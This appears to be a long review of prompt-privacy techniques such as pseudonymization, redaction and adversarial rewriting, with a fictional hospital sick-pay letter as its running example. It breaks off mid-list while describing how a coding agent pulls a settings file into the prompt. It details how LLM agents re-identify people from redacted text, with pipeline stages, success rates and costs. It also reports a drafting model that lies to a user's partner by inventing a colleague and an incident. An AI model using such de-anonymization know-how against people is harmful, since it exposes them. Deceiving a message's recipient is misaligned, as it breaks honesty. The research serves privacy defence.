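*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that sits between the user and the vendor. It looks for 22 types of detail and replaces them with realistic false values that pass the usual checks, such as card numbers with a valid checksum. The program records the replacements in a mapping table, but it offers no mathematical guarantee.

The program keeps one copy of each conversation with the real names restored for the user to see, and another with only surrogates, which it sends to the vendor with each new message. If it kept only the restored copy, the letter to Dr. Keller would go back to the vendor with the real names in it as soon as the officer asked for a shorter version.

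SurrogateShield restores names in three passes, looking first for the complete surrogate, then for parts of it, and finally for similar spellings. To avoid changing phrases like "Berg Street", it skips the later passes for any surrogate it has already found in full. As a result, if a letter has "Dr. Anna Berg" in the address line and "Dear Dr. Berg" in the greeting, the program as described would restore the real name in the address line but leave "Berg" in the greeting. Jathanna reports that no surrogates remained in the test answers, but the program would apparently count the name in this letter as restored.

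The test set consisted of 1,124 synthetic queries generated with Claude Sonnet. None of the marked details reached the vendor's side, though Jathanna had tuned the detector on the same queries. The program took 26 milliseconds per query, compared with 24 for Presidio. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original prompts, prompts with surrogates scored 94.9% and prompts with Presidio's labels 81.6%. The measure itself favours surrogates, because "Anna Berg" resembles "Maria Keller" more than "[PERSON]" does. It also compares prompts rather than answers. *Say Something Else* (2026) measured usefulness more directly and found that pseudonymization kept 98.5% of it and deletion 86.6%.

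Jathanna also asked Claude Haiku, a small model, to recover the original details from 100 altered messages. It recovered none of 196 details replaced with surrogates and three of 196 replaced with labels. That difference could easily be chance. The test shows little about whether somebody could identify the person, because Haiku had to name the replaced details and had only the message to work from. Jathanna acknowledges that SurrogateShield would not catch it if a user mentioned being the only radiologist at a regional hospital, which is almost exactly Dr. Keller's situation.

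### The mapping table as a target

A mapping table lists exactly the details the customer wanted to hide. A thief who steals a mailbox has to search thousands of harmless messages for secrets, but in a mapping table the secrets are already collected. If the hospital runs one pseudonymization service for all its staff, a single table may contain the names of every patient and employee they have written about.

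SurrogateShield encrypts a separate table for each conversation, with keys derived from a secret on the user's device. According to Jathanna, this protects against a lost laptop or a curious colleague who shares the machine, but not against malware that reads the computer's memory. But the secret is in a file on the same disk, so a thief who can read the whole disk gets the keys along with the tables. The hospital would also need to encrypt the disk.

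Elmahallawy and colleagues' system erases the table of names at the end of each session, so a later thief finds nothing, but the officer can't restore the names in an answer she reopens the next day. Prϵϵmpt can restore names without a table because it encrypts them with a key. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues count this as an advantage because the client stores no personal details. But the client has to keep the key, and anyone who obtains it, together with prompts stolen from the vendor, can decrypt every name the user ever sent.

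### One pseudonym or many?

Dr. Keller needs a single pseudonym throughout a conversation. If she were Anna Berg in the first message and Clara Holm in the second, the model would write about two doctors. *CAMP* (2026) tested pseudonyms in longer conversations and found that the answers stayed coherent as long as the pseudonyms were consistent across messages.

Reusing a surrogate across conversations helps the vendor link them. Suppose the hospital always calls her Anna Berg. One prompt mentions her sick leave, another her specialty and a third a complaint from a parent. None of these identifies her on its own, but the vendor can search for "Anna Berg" and read all three together. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes such a case, in which an AI agent with web access combined clues from masked ChatGPT conversations and named one of the users. Prϵϵmpt is also vulnerable to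 this linking, because it gives each user one key and the same name always encrypts to the same surrogate.

Elmahallawy and colleagues derive a new key for every session, so Dr. Keller gets a different name each time. The vendor can no longer link the sessions by her name, but neither can the model. If the officer returns a month later and asks for a follow-up to "the letter to Dr. Keller", any earlier chats available to the model will contain only the old pseudonym, Anna Berg. A practical compromise is to use one pseudonym per case, which the client keeps until the case is closed.

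Fresh pseudonyms also don't prevent someone from linking prompts through the details that stay in the text. If two prompts from the same hospital account both mention 3 March and €9,400, they almost certainly concern the same employee, even if they use different names.

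## How much worse are the answers?

A false name does little harm to Dr. Keller's letter if the client can change it back. Deleting her salary does more harm, because the vendor's model can then no longer calculate her sick pay. Published estimates of the overall loss vary widely. At the low end it is under 2%, while at the high end a judge preferred the original answer four times out of five. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

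### Three ways to score an answer

Task accuracy is the simplest measure. Researchers take questions with known answers, hide the sensitive details and count how many the model still gets right. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* did this with five models and eleven standard tests, and most scores fell by a few points.

Part of such a loss can come from bad filtering. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with labels, though neither word is private, and the model picked the wrong answer. Some gains were accidental too. One model corrected its answer to a medical question after the software had hidden three of the four options.

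Because a letter has no single correct version, researchers often score the answer to the altered prompt by its similarity to the answer to the original prompt. This treats the original answer as ideal, so a better letter in different words would lose points. A letter that promises €7,480 instead of €7,520 would score almost full marks, because nearly every word is the same.

The third measure is the opinion of a judge, a language model that compares two answers or scores them. Judges are better at recognising leaks than helpfulness. *PrivAct* (2026) cites a comparison with four human annotators in which agreement was 0.82 on whether a text leaked a secret but 0.56 on whether an action was helpful, where 1 is perfect. Judges also differ in reliability. On a set of hard comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6,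 on a similar scale.

Judges also have biases. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a certain position and for familiar-sounding text over factually better text. The evidence on length conflicts. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 judges, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models, including a Llama model, favoured padded answers, while Claude favoured shorter ones.

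A judge can also miss a plain error. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) describes a user who wanted a scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. The user's software asked the vendor's model about travelling from "a city in the Balkans" to "a city in Italy", and the model suggested the overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. When the software put the original cities back, it changed the suggestion to a route "by car" and dropped the ferry, although the Adriatic lies between the two ports. The judge gave this answer a perfect utility score.

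### Eight techniques and what they leaked

Agyemang and colleagues built LLM-Redactor to compare eight techniques on the same 1,300 prompts:

- Local model: a model with 3 billion parameters answers the requests that it classifies as simple.
- Redaction: pattern rules and Presidio replace details with numbered labels, which the client later turns back.
- Rephrasing: a local model rewrites the prompt without identifying details. The software rejects the new version if fewer than 70% of the technical terms survive.
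- Random word changes: the software swaps a few words for similar ones, about 1.8% of them at the default setting.
- TEE: the model runs in protected hardware on the vendor's side.
- Split inference: the customer's machine runs the first layers of the model and sends the resulting numbers instead of the text. An attacker can sometimes work back from the numbers to the words.
- Fully homomorphic encryption: the vendor computes on encrypted text.
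- Multi-party computation: several servers each receive a share of the data that is unreadable by itself. This fails if they pool their shares.

The prompts were 500 texts full of personal details, 300 configuration files with passwords and keys, 200 indirect descriptions (such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor) and 300 pieces of company code. Together they contained 4,014 marked details. The table shows the share of these details that left the device in full or in part, counting four or more consecutive characters as a part.

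| Technique | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Indirect descriptions | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redaction, pattern rules only | 81% | 52% | 100% | 91% |
| Redaction with Presidio | 15% | 32% | 95% | 59% |
| Redaction and random word changes | 18% | 30% | 95% | 52% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 14% | 32% | 94% | 56% |
| Local model for simple requests | 6% | 24% | 47% | 60% |
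| Local model and redaction | 1.2% | 6% | 45% | 38% |
| Local model, redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6% | 44% | 31% |
| TEE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split inference, homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are true by design, because Agyemang and colleagues only simulated those three techniques. The TEE figure counts text that leaves the device, whether or not the vendor can read it.

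The best practical result, 0.6%, depends heavily on the local model. It answered 94% of the requests containing personal details, and a request that stays on the device leaks nothing, even if the answer is poor. The researchers did not test how good those answers were. The requests were also easy to classify as simple, because the researchers generated all 500 from 18 templates. The local model answered only 38% of the requests containing company code.

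Some leaks were easy to fix. Employee numbers leaked in 80% of cases until the researchers added a rule for their format, which brought the rate to zero. Such a rule can't catch indirect descriptions, because they have no fixed format. The researchers used a small judge model to test whether 20 such descriptions still identified the same person or organisation. It classified 19 as identifying before any change, 19 after redaction and all 20 after rephrasing.

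### Is the loss "modest"?

Agyemang and colleagues tested answer quality for redaction alone. Qwen 3.5, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered each prompt in its original and redacted forms, then judged which answer was better. It chose the answer to the original prompt in 39 of 50 cases with personal details (78%) and 40 of 50 with passwords and keys (80%). A second judge, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, chose the answer to the original prompt in 15 of 20 cases (75%) and the answer to the redacted prompt in four.

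The researchers call this loss "modest". If redaction made no difference, an unbiased judge would prefer each version about half the time, so the loss is clearly frequent, but its exact frequency is uncertain. The 78% result from 50 cases is compatible with a true rate between 65% and 87%, and the 75% result from 20 cases is compatible with one between 53% and 89%.

The test did not measure how large the loss was. If every original answer deserved ten marks and every redacted one nine and a half, a perfect judge would prefer the original every time, so the loss may be modest.

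The second judge was meant to check whether Qwen favoured its own text, but Qwen had written both answers, so that bias would not obviously help either one. Labels left in the answers are a more likely problem. Agyemang and colleagues do not say whether they replaced the labels with the original details before judging. If they didn't, the judge may have marked down answers that the client would have repaired.

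Results from the small models may also overstate the loss. Zhou and colleagues took 533 prompts and searched for the most private version of each that still produced an acceptable answer. They started with as many details as possible removed and restored them step by step. In everyday requests to GPT-5, they could remove 85.7% of the sensitive details and make another 8.6% vaguer. They could remove 69.9% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, but only 19.3% for the version with 0.5 billion.

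*On the Impact of Anonymization* seems to contradict this, since the strongest models lost the most points. Qwen2.5-72B fell by 6.9 points on average and the much weaker Teuken-7B by 2.3, but these were similar shares of their starting scores, about 10% and 8%. Teuken also scored zero on one test before the anonymization software changed anything, so it could not lose points there. The software replaced everything it detected, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept whatever the model turned out to need.

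### When the model knows the secret

*Say Something Else* found much smaller losses than LLM-Redactor, but it studied a different kind of privacy. A model drafts a message to someone such as a manager, landlord or partner, and it reads everything, including a fact the user wants to keep from that person. The 98.5% of utility that pseudonymization kept therefore doesn't show how good the answers are when the prompt hides the fact from the vendor.

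The experiment used 792 situations and seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote its message without protection and with each of three strategies. If an employee wants time off for a job interview, the message gives no reason under suppression, a vague reason under generalization, and an invented one, such as a training course, under pseudonymization. A simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the secret from the whole conversation.

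| Strategy | Utility kept | Leakage after follow-up (0 to 1) | Rise in exact guesses through follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0.29 | 6.2 points |
| Suppression | 86.6% | 0.16 | 8.3 points |
| Generalization | about 85% | 0.24 | 11.8 points |
| Pseudonymization | 98.5% | 0.22 | 3.9 points |

Generalization lost the most privacy when the recipient asked follow-up questions. A vague reply narrows the possibilities and sounds evasive, so the recipient asks again, and the model tends to give an answer closer to the truth. An invented reason draws fewer questions because it satisfies the recipient. Still, suppression leaked the least overall with all seven models. Pseudonymization scored best only on a combined measure that also rewards utility.

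Utility here means that the message achieves the user's goal and satisfies the recipient, and a lie can do both very well. In one example, a user's partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case. The model replies that the partner has mixed up the names, and invents a different colleague and a trivial incident. The judge gave this reply full marks. *Say Something Else* rules out this strategy where the recipient needs the true value, as in medical treatment or legal proceedings. The hospital's payroll office would also need the true value.

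The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. In LLM-Redactor, the model had to answer without the details, while in *Say Something Else* it had them and used them to choose its words. LLM-Redactor also used very small models and replaced the details with labels, whereas *Say Something Else* used mostly large models and replaced them with plausible inventions. The scores aren't directly comparable either, because a judge can prefer the original answer in 80% of comparisons even if the protected answers would earn 98% of the original's marks.

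### The same detail in different tasks

Liu and colleagues took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer. They scored the answers with a reward model, which rates how good an answer is. Its scale has no natural unit, so the scores are useful only for comparison.

When users wanted a specific job done, removing facts about their family, friends or colleagues lowered the score by 14.25 points, compared with 2.07 in personal conversations. Removing health details lowered the score by 5.78 points in personal conversations, where the model used them to respond with sympathy, but raised it by a negligible 0.19 when users wanted a specific job done. Only 3% of the details in the full collection were about health, so some of these averages may be based on a few prompts.

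The researchers also tried replacing details with false ones instead of removing them. For health details in specific jobs, replacement scored 14.04 points lower than removal, because the model worked from a false condition. In personal conversations, replacement scored 1.64 points higher, since the model could still respond to an illness, even the wrong one.

Testing details one at a time can mislead, so Liu and colleagues removed them in pairs too and calculated an interaction score:

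I = ΔR(A,B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

ΔR(A) is the change in the answer's score after removing detail A alone, and ΔR(A,B) is the change after removing both. The researchers take a positive I as a sign that the details are redundant, and a negative I as a sign that they work together.

Simple cases can produce the opposite signs. Suppose a prompt gives Dr. Keller's salary both per month and per year. Removing either figure doesn't lower the answer's score, but removing both lowers it by, say, 10 points. I is then −10, although the figures are redundant. A client that tested each detail separately would wrongly mark both figures as safe to delete. The salary and the start of her leave, however, are both needed to calculate her pay. Removing either or both ruins the answer and lowers the score by the same 10 points, so I is +10.

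Liu and colleagues used their findings to train Veilmind-4B, a local model that keeps, removes or replaces each statement in a prompt and then adapts the vendor's answer. On 200 prompts, its utility setting produced answers at least as good as the originals 87% of the time, but sent 73% of the sensitive statements to the vendor. Its privacy setting sent 41%, and its answers were at least as good 66% of the time. A rival system, Papillon, sent 32%, and its answers were at least as good 24% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers. It had also generated Veilmind's training examples, so it may have favoured Veilmind's style.

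### What each kind of task needs

Rewriting, formatting and translation need the fewest personal details, and so does writing a sick-pay letter with the amount left blank. In *On the Impact of Anonymization*, GPT-4o mini's translation score fell from 0.30 to 0.27 when numbered labels replaced personal details, and Prϵϵmpt's false names caused an even smaller drop.

Calculation needs exact numbers. In one test question, the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40. After the software replaced both amounts with labels, the model answered that the euro had fallen.

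The vendor's model can write the same letter if "breast cancer" is removed from the Norhaven prompt, and it then can't mention the illness by mistake. But if the model has to calculate the sick pay, it needs the salary. Without "€9,400", it has to leave a blank or make up an amount. A false salary would be worse than a blank, because the officer might not notice that the sum is wrong.

Legal and medical judgement needs facts about the case but seldom the person's name. *On the Impact of Anonymization* found that five models lost 3 to 7 points on medical exam questions when software replaced all the personal details it detected. Zhou and colleagues withheld details more selectively, and GPT-5 still answered medical and legal questions correctly without 97% of the sensitive details. That result is probably too optimistic for real cases, because they used only questions that all nine models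 had answered correctly five times in a row.

Which details matter also depends on the question. If a doctor asked about treatment for Dr. Keller, the model would need her age and diagnosis but not her salary. If the officer asked how long the hospital must pay her, the model would need the country, and perhaps her length of service, but not the diagnosis.

Searches for facts about a named person suffer most, because a web search for "[PERSON_1]" finds nothing useful. Labels can also make answers much worse when the prompt supplies the documents. On a test of answering questions from several documents, some of them irrelevant, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. The prompts contained an average of 35 different names and other details, all replaced with labels.

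For tasks that involve several people, labels should at least be distinct. On stories that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 when all details of the same type shared one label, and 0.52 when every detail was replaced with the same blank. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no consistent difference.

### Predicting the loss before sending

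The search Zhou and colleagues used can't protect a real prompt. It compares each answer with the answer to the full text, so the customer would have to send the secret to learn whether it was necessary.

In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed having a small model on the customer's machine estimate how much the changes will harm the answer, for example by answering both the original and the changed prompt. If the two answers differ too much, the client software doesn't send the prompt. The customer avoids paying for a useless answer and can restore one detail, try a different substitute or do the task another way.

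Small models need more details than large models do, so the check would often prompt the officer to restore some that GPT-5 doesn't need.

Asking a model directly which details to keep works poorly too. When Zhou and colleagues had all nine models choose in a single step, the models usually disclosed more than necessary, and nearly always did so on medical questions. They tended to make details vaguer when deleting them would have worked, even after being told that deletion protects more.

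A hospital can avoid the problem by testing in advance on invented letters. It could write 50 typical requests about fictional employees, send the vendor each one in full and in minimized form, and have the personnel staff compare the answers without knowing which is which. The test exposes no real employee's details, and the results apply to the hospital's own tasks and the model it uses.

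## Can people still be identified after their details are removed?

A minimized prompt can work well enough for the vendor's model and still let a reader identify Dr. Keller. After the officer deletes her name, the remaining text still describes her, and a reader can look for someone who matches the description. The more people who match it, the better she is protected.

### Counting the people who fit

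Suppose Norhaven has 50,000 residents, and the officer has deleted Dr. Keller's name and specialty but left her sex, age, profession and town.

| Detail the reader learns | Share of the people left | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Norhaven | | 50,000 |
| Woman | 50% | 25,000 |
| Aged 47 | 1.5% | 375 |
| Physician | 0.2% | 0.75 |

Averaged over many towns like Norhaven, the expected number of matches is 50,000 × 0.5 × 0.015 × 0.002 = 0.75. In Norhaven, Dr. Keller certainly fits, because the letter is about her, and the other residents add 0.75 matches on average. The chance that nobody else fits is e^(−0.75), or 47%. A thief who found everyone who fits and picked one at random would pick Dr. Keller about 70% of the time.

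Multiplying the shares assumes that the traits are independent, so that 0.2% of people are physicians whatever their age and sex. But no child is a physician, and most pensioners have stopped working. If 0.4% of 47-year-old women are physicians, the expected number doubles to 1.5. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chief executives, among whom a 30-year-old woman is easier to identify than a 50-year-old man.

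Making a detail even slightly vaguer can make a person much harder to identify. "In her forties" covers ten years of age instead of one, which raises the expected number of matches from 0.75 to about 7.5. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if fewer than five people are likely to share the details, a threshold that health authorities also use when they release data. By that standard, "47" is too precise, but "in her forties" is probably acceptable.

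The phrase "the only children's heart specialist in Norhaven" fits only one person, even if the officer deletes her age and sex as well, so the calculation is unnecessary. A detector's recall doesn't reflect this problem because it counts that phrase the same as any other detail.

### From matching tables to reading text

Researchers first showed that people could be re-identified from data in tables. Around 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Free text was safer in practice, because a skilled person had to read it and follow up the clues.

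Language models removed much of that labour. In 2023 and 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues in ordinary text. This technique, called attribute inference, defeats a filter that looks only for stated facts. The risk also grows with the amount of text. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system called AutoProfiler inferred more attributes as it processed more of a user's activity.

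Attributes are not yet a name, though, and AutoProfiler's developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to see how many people fitted a profile.

### An automated search for a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the whole job. Their program compares a profile with a large set of candidates in four stages:

1. Extraction: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises whatever might identify them, such as jobs, schools, interests and details they let slip.
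2. Search: the program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the closest candidates, usually 100.
3. Verification: a cheap model chooses the likeliest candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibration: the program keeps only the matches in which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

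The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so the correct matches were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and had the program find each person's account again. When 90% of its guesses were right, the program found 68.3% of these people among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55.2% among 89,000.

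When the attacker wants to be nearly certain, most of the program's success comes from the verification stage. At 99% precision, the full program found 45.1% of the people, the search stage alone found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

Two further tests used Reddit. In one, the program used only film opinions to try to link each of 9,781 users' comments in one film forum with the same user's comments in others. It correctly linked 8.5% of the users at 90% precision. That share rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In the other test, the researchers split people's comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart. The program matched the two parts for about a third of the people at 99% precision.

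A thief may not have a list of possible matches, so Lermen and colleagues also tested an AI agent that searches the open web. The agent received summaries of 338 Hacker News users without their names. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and gave 25 wrong answers. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Their last test used the data most similar to stolen prompts. Anthropic had published redacted conversations in which 125 scientists told an AI interviewer how they use AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11 people and refused or gave no answer in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, but nobody can confirm them because Anthropic has not released the participants' names.

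Identification succeeds less often when people are less public. Wen and Li (2026) searched for the participants in all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released, most of them with people outside science, and verified 43 matches (3.4%) in *AgentDoxx*. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish papers about their projects.

The Hacker News users were easy targets too, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for that reason, but argue that a careful attacker would make no more wrong guesses about other people. Precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all:

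Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the share of targets who have a true match among the candidates.
- TPR is the share of those targets whom the program matches correctly (the recall).
- FMR is the share of those targets whom it matches to the wrong person.
- FPIR is the share of targets without a true match for whom it names somebody anyway.

The researchers estimate that a simpler version of the program would find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. To reach that precision, the program could wrongly name somebody for only about one in a million of the targets who have no match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such targets, so they must have seen no errors, but 5,000 error-free cases don't rule out a true error rate of one in 2,000. At that rate, about 98% of the program's identifications would be wrong. The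 results are much more convincing for an attacker who already has good reason to think that the target is on the list.

### Recognising the writer

Writing style can also identify an author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested this on 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Given one review, their program looks for others by the same person. It uses embeddings to narrow the candidates to 2,000 and divides these into groups of ten. A language model then picks the two in each group that most resemble the original review in sentence length, tone and word choice. The program regroups the selected reviews and repeats the comparison until at most 20 remain. It runs this tournament five times with fresh groups and adds up the scores. One run takes two to three minutes and costs about $1.

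The program ranked another review by the same person in its top five in 28% of cases and in its top 20 in 44%, compared with 0.13% for the top 20 by random guessing. But there were only 25 cases, from nine volunteers who checked the lists for their own reviews, so the true top-five rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%. Reviewers also tend to get papers on similar subjects, which may have made their reviews easier to match. The program did better on larger public collections, placing a text by the same author in its top 20 for 94% of blog posts (1,500 authors) and 88% of emails (174 authors).

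Writing style would expose the officer who wrote the Norhaven letter, not Dr. Keller. Matching style only links texts to one another, so a thief needs at least one text whose author is known to put a name to the rest. This method is a greater risk to an employee who uses a private account to ask a chatbot about reporting misconduct, even with all names removed, than it is to the hospital.

### What redaction leaves behind

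In these studies, the researchers removed the identifiers themselves or used texts that somebody else had redacted, so the results don't directly show how well a filter works. Krčo and colleagues tested 12 anonymization tools on synthetic texts about people drawn from US census records. A language model then tried to recover the details, and the researchers calculated how many Americans would share what it found. The tools left a re-identification risk of 44% when identifiers appeared in their standard form and 69% when they were written in unusual ways. The test used only people with distinctive details, so the average patient or employee would be harder to identify.

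Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. They gave the attacking models web search, and the five best identified 47% to 48% of the people. Search matters most for people the models did not learn about in training, but three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without search.

The researchers then ran Presidio, the free redaction tool, on 143 interviews in which at least one of the 12 attackers had already identified the person. It changed 0.42% of the characters and lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 62%. At least one attacker still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time period, and Presidio has no category for those.

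Tests on real medical and legal texts are older and found lower rates of identification. *DIRI* (2024) reports that a model matched 9% of redacted clinical notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand, even though software had masked every identifier that current methods recognise. A hospital employee might have access to such a database, but an outsider does not. For court decisions, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a 2023 test that found a low risk for well-anonymized Swiss cases. That result is weak evidence about the risk now, because the test was done before AI agents could follow clues across the web.

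### What a thief of prompts has to work with

Most of these attacks identify the person who wrote the text, often from hundreds of comments. The Norhaven prompt is only three sentences long, and Dr. Keller did not write it. A thief also has no ready-made list of candidates. In these respects, the published success rates probably overstate the risk of identifying someone from a single redacted letter.

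The account name can make up for much of this. Even if the officer has removed the town, the account name narrows the candidates from 50,000 residents to, say, 800 hospital employees. A hospital's website usually lists its doctors, with their specialties and often their photographs, but not its cleaners or patients. This makes doctors easier to identify, because finding the right page is the hard part of the search. In Wen and Li's tests, the attackers named the right person in 91% of cases once that person's name had appeared in a search result.

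The fully minimized version of the letter contains nothing an outsider could look up, but a colleague might still recognise the case from the date.

The thief may also have a year of the hospital's prompts and can link those that share details. An officer who checks each prompt separately will not notice what the prompts reveal together. In the film test, recall rose from 3% to 48% as the overlap grew, which suggests that small clues add up quickly.

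In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen suggests that people who post under a pseudonym ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are. If so, an AI agent probably can too. When the hospital applies this test, it should assume the investigators have the account name and last month's prompts.

### A misplaced sense of safety?

Ganesh and colleagues think that removing words from prompts gives users "a misplaced sense of safety". A user who trusts such a filter may type things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. They argue that filters rely on lists of words and categories, even though sensitivity depends on context, and that attackers can often infer what a filter removed. They also object to the sliders some tools offer for trading privacy against usefulness, because a single scale can't represent risks that differ from one situation to the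 next.

The makers of these tools seldom warn about this. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than half did not discuss how their method might fail. All 11 public tools they examined were built to protect general chatbot use rather than use in a particular field such as medicine.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no rule can specify in advance which parts of a free text are private. It concedes that removing specified information reduces the privacy risk, but by an unknown amount.

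Removing details still helps when somebody steals prompts in bulk. The attackers whom Dragos caught in 2026 were looking for working passwords and keys, which a program can find in millions of prompts within minutes. Once the client has deleted a random key, nobody can reconstruct it from the surrounding text. An attacker can infer a deleted name, but at $1 to $4 per attempt, working through a million redacted prompts would cost $1 million to $4 million, whereas searching unredacted prompts for full names next to the word "cancer" costs almost nothing.

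This cost deters only thieves who don't care whom they find. Someone who wants to know about Dr. Keller in particular can afford $4. A bulk thief can also reduce the cost by sorting the prompts with a cheap model first and spending more only on the promising ones. Lermen and colleagues similarly limited their costs by using the expensive model on one candidate per person.

Ganesh and colleagues accept that a basic filter can be useful, but argue that an imperfect one is not always better than none, since it may make users complacent. It isn't known how often this happens, and employers can influence it through training and clear rules. The researchers consider filters suitable for someone who wants help with casual emails, but not for an employee who handles confidential documents. The experiments support their view of confidential documents if the employer treats filtered text as anonymous.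 However, even Presidio lowered the attackers' success, so the experiments don't support sending those documents unfiltered.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A client can remove identifying clues through adversarial rewriting. One language model tries to infer facts about the person from the text, as an attacker would, and another edits the text so that those inferences fail. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to do both tasks and to judge whether the text still makes sense.

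Given the Norhaven prompt, the attacker would first infer that the person is a female children's heart specialist, aged 47, in Norhaven. The editor might change the description to "a senior doctor at a regional hospital". In the next round, the attacker would still infer the sex from "her" and the profession from "doctor", and the editor would write "an employee". The loop stops when the attacker can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

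*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extends this method in a system called AURA, which also searches for unusual details that could identify the person, such as a rare project. AURA then masks every risky passage, writes several possible replacements and chooses the safest. If some are equally safe, it chooses the one that loses the least content. The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. Three new attackers with web search then tried to identify the speakers again.

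| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to a model to anonymize the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| The same with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| Earlier attacker-and-editor loop | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA with a fixed list of eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8–14 | 73% |
| The same with two open-weight Qwen models | 3–12 | 73–75% |
| AURA with added details for each person | 0–7 | 72–76% |
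| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the results for the three attackers. "Content kept" is the share of 4,758 pairs, each combining a fact about the speaker with something they said, that a judge could still recover. This measure suits researchers who want to analyse interviews, but it is too strict for a sick-pay letter, which doesn't need Dr. Keller's specialty. The detailed instructions did worse than the short ones, probably because they also listed what the model should preserve.

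The best version of AURA is hard to use for protecting prompts. In the tests with Qwen, a different model with web search drew up the list of risky details. A hospital that did the same would send the original letter to a second vendor, and even if it ran that model itself, the search engine would receive queries about Dr. Keller. The version with the fixed list needs no web search, but it covers only age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth, so it would not look for the diagnosis or the start of the leave. Krčo and colleagues found the same weakness in the earlier loop, which reduced the risk drastically when it was given the exact attributes to hide and much less when it was given a generic list.

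*Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that a small local model running the loop can also ruin the text's usefulness. Li and colleagues got more encouraging results with Qwen models, but these have 27 and 35 billion parameters, more than an ordinary office computer can handle comfortably.

A smaller model can at least find the risky passages. Wen and Li trained one with 7 billion parameters on records of how attackers had identified people. Deleting the passages it marked lowered the attackers' average success to 35% on the same 143 interviews, compared with 62% after Presidio. Replacing true details with false ones lowered it to 34%, but the software doing this had a list of each person's real attributes. Several attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details can also send an attacker to the wrong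 person. When attackers had the right name in their search results and still chose somebody else, 82% of their answers named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

All these results depend on which model the attacker uses. GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, identified 27% of the people in the interviews masked with Presidio, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79% at its highest reasoning setting. A thief can keep stolen prompts until a better model comes out, so the hospital should remove more than is needed to stop today's attackers.

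## Does filtering work when an AI agent gathers the data?

An officer can read what she types before sending it, but an AI agent adds most of the prompt after she presses Enter. If she writes "Draft the sick-pay letter for Dr. Keller", the model may search the staff database, open last year's letters and look through her mail. The agent program then sends whatever it finds to the vendor, and a filter that checks only typed text misses this data.

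### How a password gets into the prompt

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything again. Suppose a programmer at the hospital asks such an agent why the payroll export stopped working, and the settings file contains the password for the payroll database.

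1. The agent program sends the question, its own instructions, a list of tools and the path of the current folder, which may already include the programmer's name.
2. The vendor's model asks to read the settings file, which programmers often call .env.
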